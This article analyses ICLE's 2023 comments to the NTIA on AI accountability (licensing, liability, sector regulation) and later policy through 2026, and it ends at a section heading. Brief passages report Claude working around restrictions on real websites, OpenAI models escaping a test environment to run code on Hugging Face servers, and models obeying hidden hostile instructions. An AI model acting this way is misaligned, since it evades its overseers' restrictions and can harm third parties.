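# ICLE's 2023 comments to the NTIA on AI accountability: Kristian Stout and co-authors on licensing, audits and existing law

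## The 2023 consultation and ICLE's objection to regulating "AI" as one thing

On 12 June 2023 the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center in Portland, Oregon, sent the US government 23 pages of advice on how to hold developers and users of artificial intelligence accountable. In the filing, *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) opposed a single AI regulator and a licensing system for AI development. They preferred to let existing law deal with harm when it happens and leave safety rules to the agencies that already oversee particular products, such as medical devices. American policy writers were still debating much the same choice in December 2026.

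### What the NTIA asked, and who answered

The consultation came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA cannot impose binding rules on AI companies, and it promised only a report in the notice it published in the Federal Register (2023) on 13 April.

NTIA asked the public 34 questions, most of them about "assurance", meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that an AI system is lawful, safe and effective. It asked about audits (usually an outside review against accepted benchmarks), assessments (usually a company's own review of its risks) and certifications. It also asked what these cost, who should pay, when in a system's life they should happen, and whether the lack of a federal AI law was an obstacle. The word "licensing" appears in none of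 the questions, although NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) described the request as covering "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing". Licensing was already under public discussion by the time comments closed, because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended it to the Senate in May.

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. By its count, about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations or people writing for them. Industry and its trade associations submitted roughly 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. Nearly half of the individuals objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit, according to NTIA's resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024).

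### ICLE and its method

ICLE calls itself a nonprofit, nonpartisan research center that applies law and economics to public policy. Law and economics is a school of legal thought that treats legal rules much like prices, as incentives people respond to, and judges them by the behavior they produce and its cost. Stout and colleagues apply this method in the filing, reducing AI accountability to cost-benefit analysis and pressing NTIA to count AI's benefits along with its harms. According to the profile site InfluenceWatch, ICLE takes donations from individuals, foundations and businesses and does not disclose its donors. It is therefore unclear whether any of them have a stake in AI rules.

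Kristian Stout, the first of the six authors, is ICLE's director of innovation policy and works on competition, telecommunications and AI. Stout is a lawyer who, according to ICLE's *Kristian Stout*, previously worked as a web developer, a chief technology officer and a lecturer in computer science at Rutgers University. The others were Brian Albrecht, ICLE's chief economist; Geoffrey Manne, its president and founder; and three senior scholars, Mikolaj Barczentewicz, Eric Fruits and Julian Morris.

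Two legal terms matter throughout ICLE's comments. An *ex ante* rule is a requirement that a business must meet before any harm occurs, or regardless of whether it does. An *ex post* remedy follows harm or wrongdoing. Most restaurants are subject to both. A health inspection that the kitchen must pass before it opens is an ex ante rule, and the damages that a court awards to a diner with food poisoning are an ex post remedy. The inspection may prevent the illness, but every kitchen bears the cost, including the clean ones. The lawsuit costs careful kitchens little, but it comes after the diner is already ill and depends on proving which meal was to blame.

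ICLE leaned strongly towards ex post remedies for AI, but its first argument was a separate one about the breadth of the category. A rule can be narrow and still be ex ante, as many safety standards for medical devices are. Stout and colleagues wanted regulators to uphold those standards whether or not a device contains AI.

### One label for unlike things

NTIA took its definition of an AI system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. It covers, roughly, any machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. NTIA also included any "automated systems" that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Stout and colleagues objected that this scope "could be read to cover virtually all software". The wording allows that reading,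 since a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales produces a prediction for a given objective, and a spam filter makes a decision.

ICLE next argued that the technologies labelled "AI" have little in common. A large language model, which generates text, works differently from a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in stages. The recommender system on a shopping site may run on machine learning or on basic statistics. Search engines and video games also contain software "smarts" of some sort. If legislators write one law for all of these, they have to base it on the abstract term and will overlook the differences. ICLE called this mistake "regulatory overaggregation".

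Stout and colleagues expected regulating "AI" as one thing to cause several problems. Rules designed with "AI" in mind would also apply to ordinary software, which they would fit badly. Legislators would be regulating far more than they had told the public, which would weaken the democratic legitimacy of the result. An agency responsible for so wide a field would have to simplify, and would miss some real harms. A broad framework, once in place, might also crowd out better-suited rules later.

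These are mostly predictions, and the evidence for them in the filing is thin. ICLE wrote that NTIA had already acknowledged the problem of missed harms, but in the passage ICLE quoted from the notice, NTIA warned that auditors may scope an audit too narrowly and so create a "false sense" of assurance. That is a sensible worry about audits, but it does not show that a broad law overlooks harm.

A definition also matters less in a consultation than in a statute. In the same Federal Register notice, NTIA wrote that the right method would probably depend on risk, sector and use. It expected accountability mechanisms to be "heterogeneous", at least in the near term, and asked whether policy should be sectoral, horizontal (the same across all sectors) or some combination. So ICLE was arguing in part against a position that NTIA had not taken. Its objection applied better to the draft EU AI Act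 and to Altman's proposal for a central regulator.

### The comparisons

ICLE supported the premise mainly by analogy. The best-known analogy comes from Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge whom ICLE's *About L&E Programs* counts among the great scholars of its tradition. According to Stout and colleagues, Easterbrook warned in 1996 that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse", and ICLE thought the same of a "law of AI". Many legal disputes involve horses but have nothing else in common. Someone who buys a lame horse needs contract law, while someone kicked by a horse needs the law of injuries.

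The later history of the internet only partly supports this. Congress never wrote a general code for cyberspace, but it did pass laws on specific internet issues, including the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. A new technology can raise a specific problem that older law handles badly, and a statute addressing only that problem is much narrower than a law of the horse.

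Stout and colleagues cited nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at very small scales, as a precedent inside government. By their account, the Obama administration settled on a context-specific approach in 2011, after years of debate, because nanotechnology is not really a single technology. The approach focused on how a given tool changed the risks and benefits of a specific application, not on its scale. ICLE made a similar point with chemicals, which it thought a better comparison for AI than railroads or nuclear power. No central body licenses every aspect of making and using chemicals. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration limits what workers breathe and touch, and consumer-protection bodies deal with adulterated goods.

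The chemicals example is weaker support for ICLE's position than it first appears, because the United States also has a general chemicals statute. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before producing most new chemicals. American law therefore regulates chemicals close to their source as well as at the later stages ICLE described. If AI resembles chemicals, that is a reason to consider both kinds of regulation for AI.

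ICLE's longest comparison is between privacy and intellectual property. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy, "the right to be let alone", which Stout and colleagues read as something close to a property right in one's public identity. That idea covers part of the harm of publishing someone's intimate pictures without consent, but it leaves out the distress and the damage to reputation. It is even less suited to the sale of cellphone location data to bounty hunters, where the danger is stalking and physical harm. ICLE concluded that a law built on "privacy" in the abstract will tend to fit such different injuries badly. It offered intellectual property law as the alternative model. Copyrights and patents have separate statutes, with separate rights and remedies, and judges still borrow between them when it helps. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court applied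 a patent doctrine about products with "substantial noninfringing uses" to video recorders in a copyright case.

The privacy example is weak evidence because the United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the bounty-hunter sales don't show that such a law failed. NTIA asked whether the lack of one was a barrier to AI accountability. The patent example is stronger, but it supports a slightly different conclusion from ICLE's. Patent law applies to drugs, engines and computer chips alike, which seems to suggest that a statute should address one kind of problem wherever it occurs. That is different from leaving AI to the separate regulators of each industry.

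### Models that feed every sector

The premise is harder to defend for general-purpose models. A single language model can support a hospital's note-taking software, a bank's customer service and a school's tutoring program. NTIA had asked where accountability efforts should focus along the chain from developer to customer. Stout and colleagues answered that they should focus on the finished product. They argued that most users do not care whether a product is written in C++ or Java, and have as little reason to care which algorithm predicts the text. If the product malfunctions, they argued, what matters is the malfunction and who is responsible for it.

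This is reasonable when the fault lies in the product. But if the model itself has a weakness, such as obeying hostile instructions hidden in documents it reads, the hospital, the bank and the school all inherit it. Three regulators would have to find it separately, and none of the three customers could retrain the model. On ICLE's own cost-benefit terms, it would probably be cheaper to address the weakness in the model itself.

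The comments to NTIA contained good arguments for placing responsibility on developers and for placing it on deployers, the organizations that put a model to use. Goodman reports that developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of their models, while deployers control the context of use and may fine-tune the model in ways that add or remove dangers. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable.

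Commenters also disagreed about which institutions should oversee AI. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, wanted to rely on existing sector regulators and equip them for AI. Google DeepMind suggested a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central agency would guide sector regulators. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, wanted sector regulators to handle immediate harms and a new AI regulator to take a wider view. NTIA favored sector-specific accountability, since spotting risks in health care or finance often takes knowledge of the field, but Goodman also recommended "horizontal capacity" in existing or new government agencies. The stated reason is that some risks cross sectors, both in general-purpose models and in specialized systems used in unintended settings. Officials with this capacity could keep registries of high-risk systems and of incidents, develop common baseline requirements,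 and give technical and legal help to agencies that lack it. NTIA thus accepted much of ICLE's argument about sectors, but not that sector regulation is enough.

Some risks may also arise before any product exists. In 2023 Stout and colleagues rejected the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any intellectual task a human can, as a basis for new regulation. They described the systems of the day as "essentially just advanced prediction engines", but conceded that they might in theory have to revisit the presumption as the technology progressed. By November 2026 one proposal under discussion was to make AI labs evaluate their internal models before using them to develop the next generation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, found this more practical in principle than a ban on self-improving AI, which would first need a clear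 definition, though he questioned who would set the criteria. Like ICLE, he favours existing law within each industry by default. But a model that a lab uses only in-house has no customer and belongs to no sector, so regulation that begins with the product cannot reach it.

California, New York and Illinois have since avoided the problem of defining AI with laws that cover only the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes these laws, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They apply based on the size of the developer and the scale of the model, so they don't cover the maker of a spam filter. ICLE's objection to breadth therefore has little force against them. Its objection to regulating models rather than their uses still applies, because the duties fall on a model's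 developer regardless of what customers later do with it.

On 4 December 2026, Howell (2026) argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also for AEI, that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In Howell's view, frontier developers cannot manage the risks alone and should not be expected to. Treating the two as equally important is a milder position than ICLE took in 2023, and it leaves room for rules on both frontier models and the industries that use AI.

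Two days earlier, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) had argued against the sector-first view in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use shortcuts to ship software on time and have to fix the problems later. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments take on "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries to cover a new technology. AI companies also depend on data brokers, cloud providers, search engines and app stores, and Ramzanali and Lenhart hold that the government never dealt with the problems in those markets either. They want Congress to rework the whole regulatory structure and create a new expert agency. Like ICLE, they are concerned with how well a law fits what it regulates. A statute on "AI" may cover too much, but an older statute may also fit badly because nobody who drafted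 it had AI in mind. Which problem does more damage depends on how far courts and agencies can extend existing law.

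## Existing law and remedies after harm

ICLE expected courts and agencies to extend existing law to many AI harms. It told NTIA that policymakers should start with a tangible harm rather than a thought experiment, then ask which existing laws cover it and how AI might change the way those laws apply. They should add new controls only if the harm is of a new kind or falls outside every existing legal regime. Even then, Stout and colleagues wanted legislation to be incremental and to state principles, so that judges could keep working out the details case by case.

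The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law, and other writers still use it. Chisholm restated it in October 2026 in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank, but left more room for regulation that applies before any harm occurs. Chisholm asks lawmakers who want such regulation to identify a specific danger, explain what existing law fails to cover and keep the new rule no broader than the problem.

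### Cameras, video recorders and switchblades

Stout and colleagues began by arguing that a single accountability law for all cameras would be absurd, even if photography were new and people could imagine many ways to do harm with it. The law instead forbids particular uses, such as secret filming. When a burglar photographs a house before breaking in, prosecutors care about the surveillance and the burglary rather than the camera. ICLE applied the same reasoning to a proposed EU ban on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime. It argued that if the police could get 80% of the same result from public data and a spreadsheet, banning the AI version would not stop the practice.

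ICLE also drew a test for tools with both good and bad uses from the 1984 video-recorder case, which it had cited for borrowing from patent law. Television and film companies had sued Sony because customers used its Betamax machines to copy programs. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that recording a program to watch later was fair use. It also held that Sony was not liable for customers who did infringe, since the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". ICLE concluded that policymakers should weigh the likelihood of harmful uses against that of harmless or beneficial ones. It added that the government never created a regulatory and licensing regime for video recorders, though it knew some people used them illegally.

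The case helps ICLE less than this suggests. The Court asked whether the machine was capable of substantial lawful use, which is an easier test to pass than weighing good uses against bad. Congress also later regulated the machines through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which requires manufacturers of VHS recorders to build in copy-control technology whether or not the buyer ever copies anything unlawfully.

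ICLE accepted that legislators sometimes ban an object outright. Many jurisdictions prohibit switchblades, nunchaku and throwing stars, and federal law forbids felons to possess firearms. Stout and colleagues said these bans exist because, in most contexts, the items have no use except breaking the law. They noted that many chemicals that could be used as poisons are still sold as cleaning agents or fertilizers. This explanation omits how much harm a misuse could cause. Dynamite has mostly legitimate uses, but buyers need a federal license or permit because one misuse can kill many people. Whether an AI model is more like a cleaning agent or dynamite depends on what it can do, so counting its lawful uses is not enough to decide.

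### Deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

The filing's most detailed example is the deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Stout and colleagues saw deepfakes as the latest form of forgery and argued that victims already had the legal remedies they needed. In New York, a victim could sue for defamation if a fake implied that they had posed for an explicit picture, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, or for unjust enrichment. Under federal law, a victim could also sue for false endorsement, and for copyright infringement if they owned the original picture. ICLE therefore called many state deepfake bills unnecessary and potentially counterproductive, using a 2018 New York bill as its main example. New York had already enacted a narrower law in 2020 that lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves.

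Most of these claims are against the person who made or posted the fake, who is often anonymous, and any damages come long after the image has spread. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects the website from most of them. The copyright owner of the original photograph can bring a claim against the website, but that owner is usually whoever took the photograph.

Congress addressed part of this gap with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Existing law gave most victims no comparable way to get a picture taken down quickly, so ICLE was too confident that existing law was enough. The Act still follows ICLE's method, because it addresses one specific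 harm, covers real photographs as well as fakes, and leaves fraud and political deepfakes to other laws.

### When nobody has misused the product

Late in the filing, Stout and colleagues suggested that NTIA might do better to examine how a strict-liability or product-liability regime could work for AI. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they weren't careless. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm from defective products. ICLE argued that such regimes make developers responsible for ensuring that their products behave properly, and assure consumers of a remedy if they don't.

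This seems to contradict an earlier heading in the filing, "Focus on the harm and the wrongdoers, not the innovators". Its examples all involve deliberate misuse, such as a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by a protected characteristic, or a criminal who uses ChatGPT for fraud. The two pieces of advice are compatible if one is about misuse and the other about malfunction, just as Sony would have been liable for a recorder that caught fire even though it was not liable for its customers' copying.

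The distinction is harder to draw for chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, any fault lies in how the company trained and designed it, since nobody has misused it and no component has broken. A camera manufacturer has no comparable influence over what a photographer does.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a case of this kind go ahead. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide had sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, and Google, where the company's founders had worked before starting it and after leaving it. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. But she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, one of the torts ICLE had relied on to address deepfakes.

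That ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and no jury ever heard it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle multiple lawsuits by families, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability in the court filings. A settlement may compensate a family, but it produces no verdict or appeal. ICLE wanted AI law to emerge from a "bottom-up, case-by-case process", and that process is slow if the leading cases settle before a court decides them.

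State governments may take more cases to judgment. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answers that its protections for different age groups lead the industry. The suits are at an early stage, but courts have long heard claims that a company misdescribed its product. If the states win, ICLE will have a good example of existing law applied to AI.

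A general strict-liability rule would go beyond existing law. Steven Shavell's encyclopedia article *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability is mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In a negligence case, the court must determine how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took, which is difficult when even the developer cannot fully explain a model's behavior. Under strict liability, the court can skip both questions, but the victim must still prove that the product caused the harm.

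Strict liability also affects how much of an activity companies undertake. A careful company that is liable only for negligence doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to release a risky product less widely. Under strict liability, it pays for all of them. ICLE's suggestion could therefore place a heavy burden on developers, even though it requires no license or audit.

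### Four conditions for relying on lawsuits

Law and economics has a standard explanation of why the threat of damages can replace detailed rules. In Shavell's notation, a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it will choose that level of care without a regulator specifying it.

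In practice, companies often face a smaller sum. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Shavell identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge mostly favor ICLE's case for relying on remedies after harm. Developers know more about their own models than an agency does, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. But developers cannot always predict what a model will do. Stout and his colleagues themselves praised AI tools for discoveries that the tools' developers had not anticipated.

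Running costs also support ICLE's position, at least for low-risk products. A liability system costs money only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator usually has to check companies that never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

ICLE's argument is weaker on how likely harmed people are to sue, which NTIA discussed in the liability chapter of its final report, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased algorithm may never find out that a company used AI, let alone prove that it caused the harm. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that such plaintiffs might lack the information to establish even a basic case.

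One remedy is to raise the damages. If victims succeed only a quarter of the time, damages of four times the harm give the company the same incentive as paying for the harm every time. Another is to make proof easier. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes reforms that account for the difficulty victims have in gathering evidence, including the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive that the EU proposed but never adopted.

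NTIA quoted ICLE twice in its notes to the chapter. Note 296 gives ICLE's view that the right approach is to examine how AI interacts with existing law, alongside comments from others who saw gaps in that law. Note 297 cites ICLE's criticism of the EU AI Act. NTIA did not choose between these views. It considered AI liability largely beyond the scope of its report and left it to courts, agencies and legislatures. But it concluded that "accountability inputs", such as audits and disclosures, could help injured people understand what had happened to them and decide whether to sue. ICLE tended to treat duties imposed before harm and remedies after it as alternatives, but when a harm is hidden, a lawsuit may depend on a disclosure that the company had to make beforehand.

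### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. Suppose a $3 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, so it is worth buying. But a company with only $100 million to lose would save $500,000 in expected damages, so it would rather take the risk.

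Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company can run short of money long before it causes a catastrophe. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Lawsuits were only part of the problem. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites the news site 404 Media's reporting on the executive's court declaration.

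Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported in early December that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, and that the winning bidder for the app and ongoing business had offered $24.7 million in cash. Even if both deals close, the cash will not cover the debts.

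This probably means that people with claims against the company will be paid later and receive less. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the debtor. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) describes how a federal judge halted voice actors' suit against Lovo, a voice-generation company, when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2026. Injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and a buyer can often acquire the business free of old claims.

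Character.AI announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell, license or dispose of all or substantially all of its assets, so plaintiffs may have little left to recover from it afterwards. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the October court papers it reviewed about how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits. It is also unclear whether the families who settled in January had been paid by then, though Google can still afford its share.

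No company could pay for the largest harms that AI might cause. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that these harms greatly exceed the liquidation value of AI companies, and that court judgments above that value "deter nothing". COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. Some catastrophes might also leave no functioning courts.

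Weil recommends compulsory insurance for losses that private capital can cover, and punitive damages for near misses, high enough to make developers pay for the risk of the catastrophe they nearly caused. This keeps an ex post remedy useful for extreme risks, but it depends on someone noticing the near miss and proving it in court. Case-by-case law also develops only as cases arise, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that frontier AI has not yet produced frequent disasters.

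Shavell thought liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical lawsuits, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment needed direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and those who cause harm may escape paying for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, arguing that tort law is reasonably well suited to harms from consumer robots and self-driving cars but that its weaknesses are most acute in the development of frontier models. By the standards of law and economics, ICLE's own school, the case for relying on lawsuits is therefore good for most uses of AI but poor for the most dangerous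 ones.

### Extreme risk

ICLE avoided this difficulty in 2023 by setting extreme risk aside. Stout and colleagues rejected fears of AGI as a basis for regulation. They called it "irresponsible" to compare the danger from AI with pandemics or nuclear war, as a group of AI scientists and other public figures had just done in a one-sentence statement, and worried that doomsday headlines would numb the public to real harms. They also thought it highly unlikely that developers would "accidentally stumble onto AGI" by connecting a few thousand prediction engines, but OpenAI and its rivals were trying to build AGI deliberately.

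ICLE had allowed for a rethink if the technology progressed, and by late 2026 it had progressed a great deal. In October, Anthropic refuted a central hypothesis of computer science in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after an internal version of its model Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal" AGI before 2028 at more than half, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. These developments don't prove that AI could end humanity, but describing AI systems as "advanced prediction engines" is no longer an adequate reason to dismiss the possibility.

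AI systems now also take actions on their own that ICLE's emphasis on wrongdoers does not cover. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping, and called the impact minimal. If such an action did serious damage, there might be no human misuser to sue, and the claim would have to be against the developer. In that case, the filing's suggestion of strict liability would be more useful than its advice to leave innovators alone.

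### ICLE's advice since 2025

ICLE has kept to its harm-first rule. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked in September 2025 which federal rules were holding back AI, ICLE recommended "strategic forbearance", meaning enforcing existing, technology-neutral laws while gathering evidence about what goes wrong. It cited a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a company whose recruiting software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. The settlement is good evidence that discrimination law applies to software, but a programmed age limit is much easier to prove than a bias a model has picked up from its training data.

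The economic argument is that waiting has "option value", because a government that waits can still write a rule later, when it knows more, whereas a premature rule may be hard to undo. ICLE took this idea from a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental preservation. There, the irreversible step is developing the land, so the argument favors caution about development. For AI, it favors waiting to regulate only if the harms are easier to reverse than the rules.

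ICLE's model for forbearance was a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. In it, Congress postponed most safety rules protecting passengers but required their informed consent. ICLE acknowledged that the Federal Aviation Administration could still license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public. The precedent therefore kept ex ante protection for people who had not accepted the risks.

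ICLE also asked Congress to override state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws, including tort law. These aims could conflict, because a court hearing a product-liability suit over a chatbot under state law has to decide whether the company designed it badly. ICLE wanted broad wording modeled on the Airline Deregulation Act, which the Supreme Court has read to override some common-law claims as well as statutes. Unless Congress drafted the exception for tort law carefully, the override could remove the remedy ICLE relies on.

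Stout returned to these themes in an ICLE statement on 20 March 2026, when the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (ICLE, 2026). Stout welcomed the framework's "focus on harms rather than speculative risks" and its reliance on existing legal institutions where possible, but warned that political pressure in Congress could undermine this restraint. Stout also expected legislation and litigation to settle the limits of state authority.

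## Licensing and the cost to new entrants

Licensing was a prominent alternative to ICLE's reliance on existing law in 2023. On 16 May, four weeks before ICLE submitted its comments, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. His written testimony was looser, recommending "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold, along with internal and external testing before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Registration only informs the government that a model exists, while a licensing agency can refuse permission. Altman also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's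 Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

The best argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that encode what the model has learned), anyone can copy them, and no court can recall every copy. If the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, damages would come too late, and only a check before release could prevent the harm. Drug regulators use such checks. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to clear thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In countries that had allowed the drug, thousands of children were born with severe limb defects.

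Licensing, however, only constrains developers who are subject to it. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model Kimi K3. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even skeptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. No American licensor could have stopped the release. A check before release can also come too late. Five days after Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Altman's phrase "any effort" could cover development as well as release, but the agency would then have to supervise research, a much bigger job than approving products.

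### ICLE's objections

Stout and colleagues thought a central AI agency would mostly duplicate existing ones. They also warned that a single licensor might set the wrong requirements for industries as different as health care and transportation, which existing regulators know better. ICLE allowed that licensing might suit some narrow uses, such as military weapons.

This objection is strong against licensing every AI product, which is roughly what ICLE described when it wrote of permission to commercialize "a particular piece of code". It is weaker against Altman's proposal, because an agency can test whether a model writes dangerous malware without knowing how hospitals work, and only a handful of companies would have to apply. Stout and colleagues also said NTIA had acknowledged that licensing would be fraught, but the passage they quoted is about how auditors should divide responsibility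 between a developer and its customers, and does not mention licenses.

The objection about delay applies to any licensing system. ICLE warned that companies might need permission even to correct errors in products already on the market, which could leave a security flaw open while officials reviewed the repair. It also expected the United States to fall behind foreign competitors. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar case in August 2026. He wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and that models would wait in long queues while China adopted no such constraints. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

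ICLE's own model, medical-device regulation, has the same problem, because the FDA must clear or approve most devices of moderate or high risk before anyone can sell them. Congress partly solved the problem for fixes in December 2022, when it let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then update the device without a new application. A licensing law for AI could copy this, although retraining a model to fix one fault may also change its other capabilities.

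Stout and colleagues also distrusted officials' incentives. An official who approves a harmful product takes the blame, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked product usually never learn what they missed. ICLE concluded that a regulator unable to settle the tradeoffs would slow or stop the technology. The worry is reasonable, but ICLE supported it with a study of the FDA, one of the sector regulators it wanted to leave in charge of AI.

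### Two ways a rule can favor an incumbent

ICLE also objected that licensing would protect OpenAI from competition. It did not accuse Altman of intending this, since a company can benefit from a rule it supports in good faith. But ICLE conflated two mechanisms that work differently.

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. Suppose complying with a rule costs $1 million a year. A company that sells a million units a year pays $1 per unit, while one that sells 10,000 pays $100 per unit. The smaller company may leave the market or never enter it. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of making one more unit, so it gives the remaining companies no immediate reason to raise prices, but they benefit later from having fewer competitors.

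A rule can also add a per-unit cost, and then the incumbent can gain even if no competitor leaves. Suppose the rule adds $2 to smaller rivals' cost per unit and $1.50 to the incumbent's. If the rivals' costs determine the market price, the price rises by $2 and the incumbent's profit per unit rises by 50 cents. ICLE left out the sales that the incumbent loses at the higher price. If the incumbent's profit per unit rises from $4 to $4.50, its total profit rises only if its sales fall by less than about 11%.

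Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. In a second article, from 1987, they listed lobbying for regulations that disadvantage rivals as one method. The coal case in the filing, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, reached the Supreme Court in 1965. A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large coal companies had agreed on high wages to drive small mines out of business. Large mines had more machinery and used less labor, so the same wage increase cost them less per ton. The economist Oliver Williamson showed in 1968 that a dominant company facing a fringe of small competitors could profit from such an increase.

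The incumbent gains in this way only if the rule costs its rivals more per unit, the rivals determine the price, and customers lack good alternatives that escape the rule. AI meets these conditions poorly. A license would mainly be a fixed cost, because safety tests cost money per model rather than per answer. Unless the rule also covers free open-weight models, customers can switch to them, which limits how far anyone can raise prices. ICLE's $1 million example is therefore more relevant to AI than its coal case.

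ICLE gave no data on the cost of complying with AI rules. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon roughly estimated that testing would cost about 0.1% as much as training a model, then raised the figure to 1% after people at AI labs said that most of the expense would be in complexity, staff and delay. The critic the commenter was answering thought this was too low, because safety work also slows down everyone else in the company. Even if 1% is right for a leading lab, the share would probably be higher for a small developer, because its tests would not shrink in proportion to its budget.

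### Evidence from European privacy law

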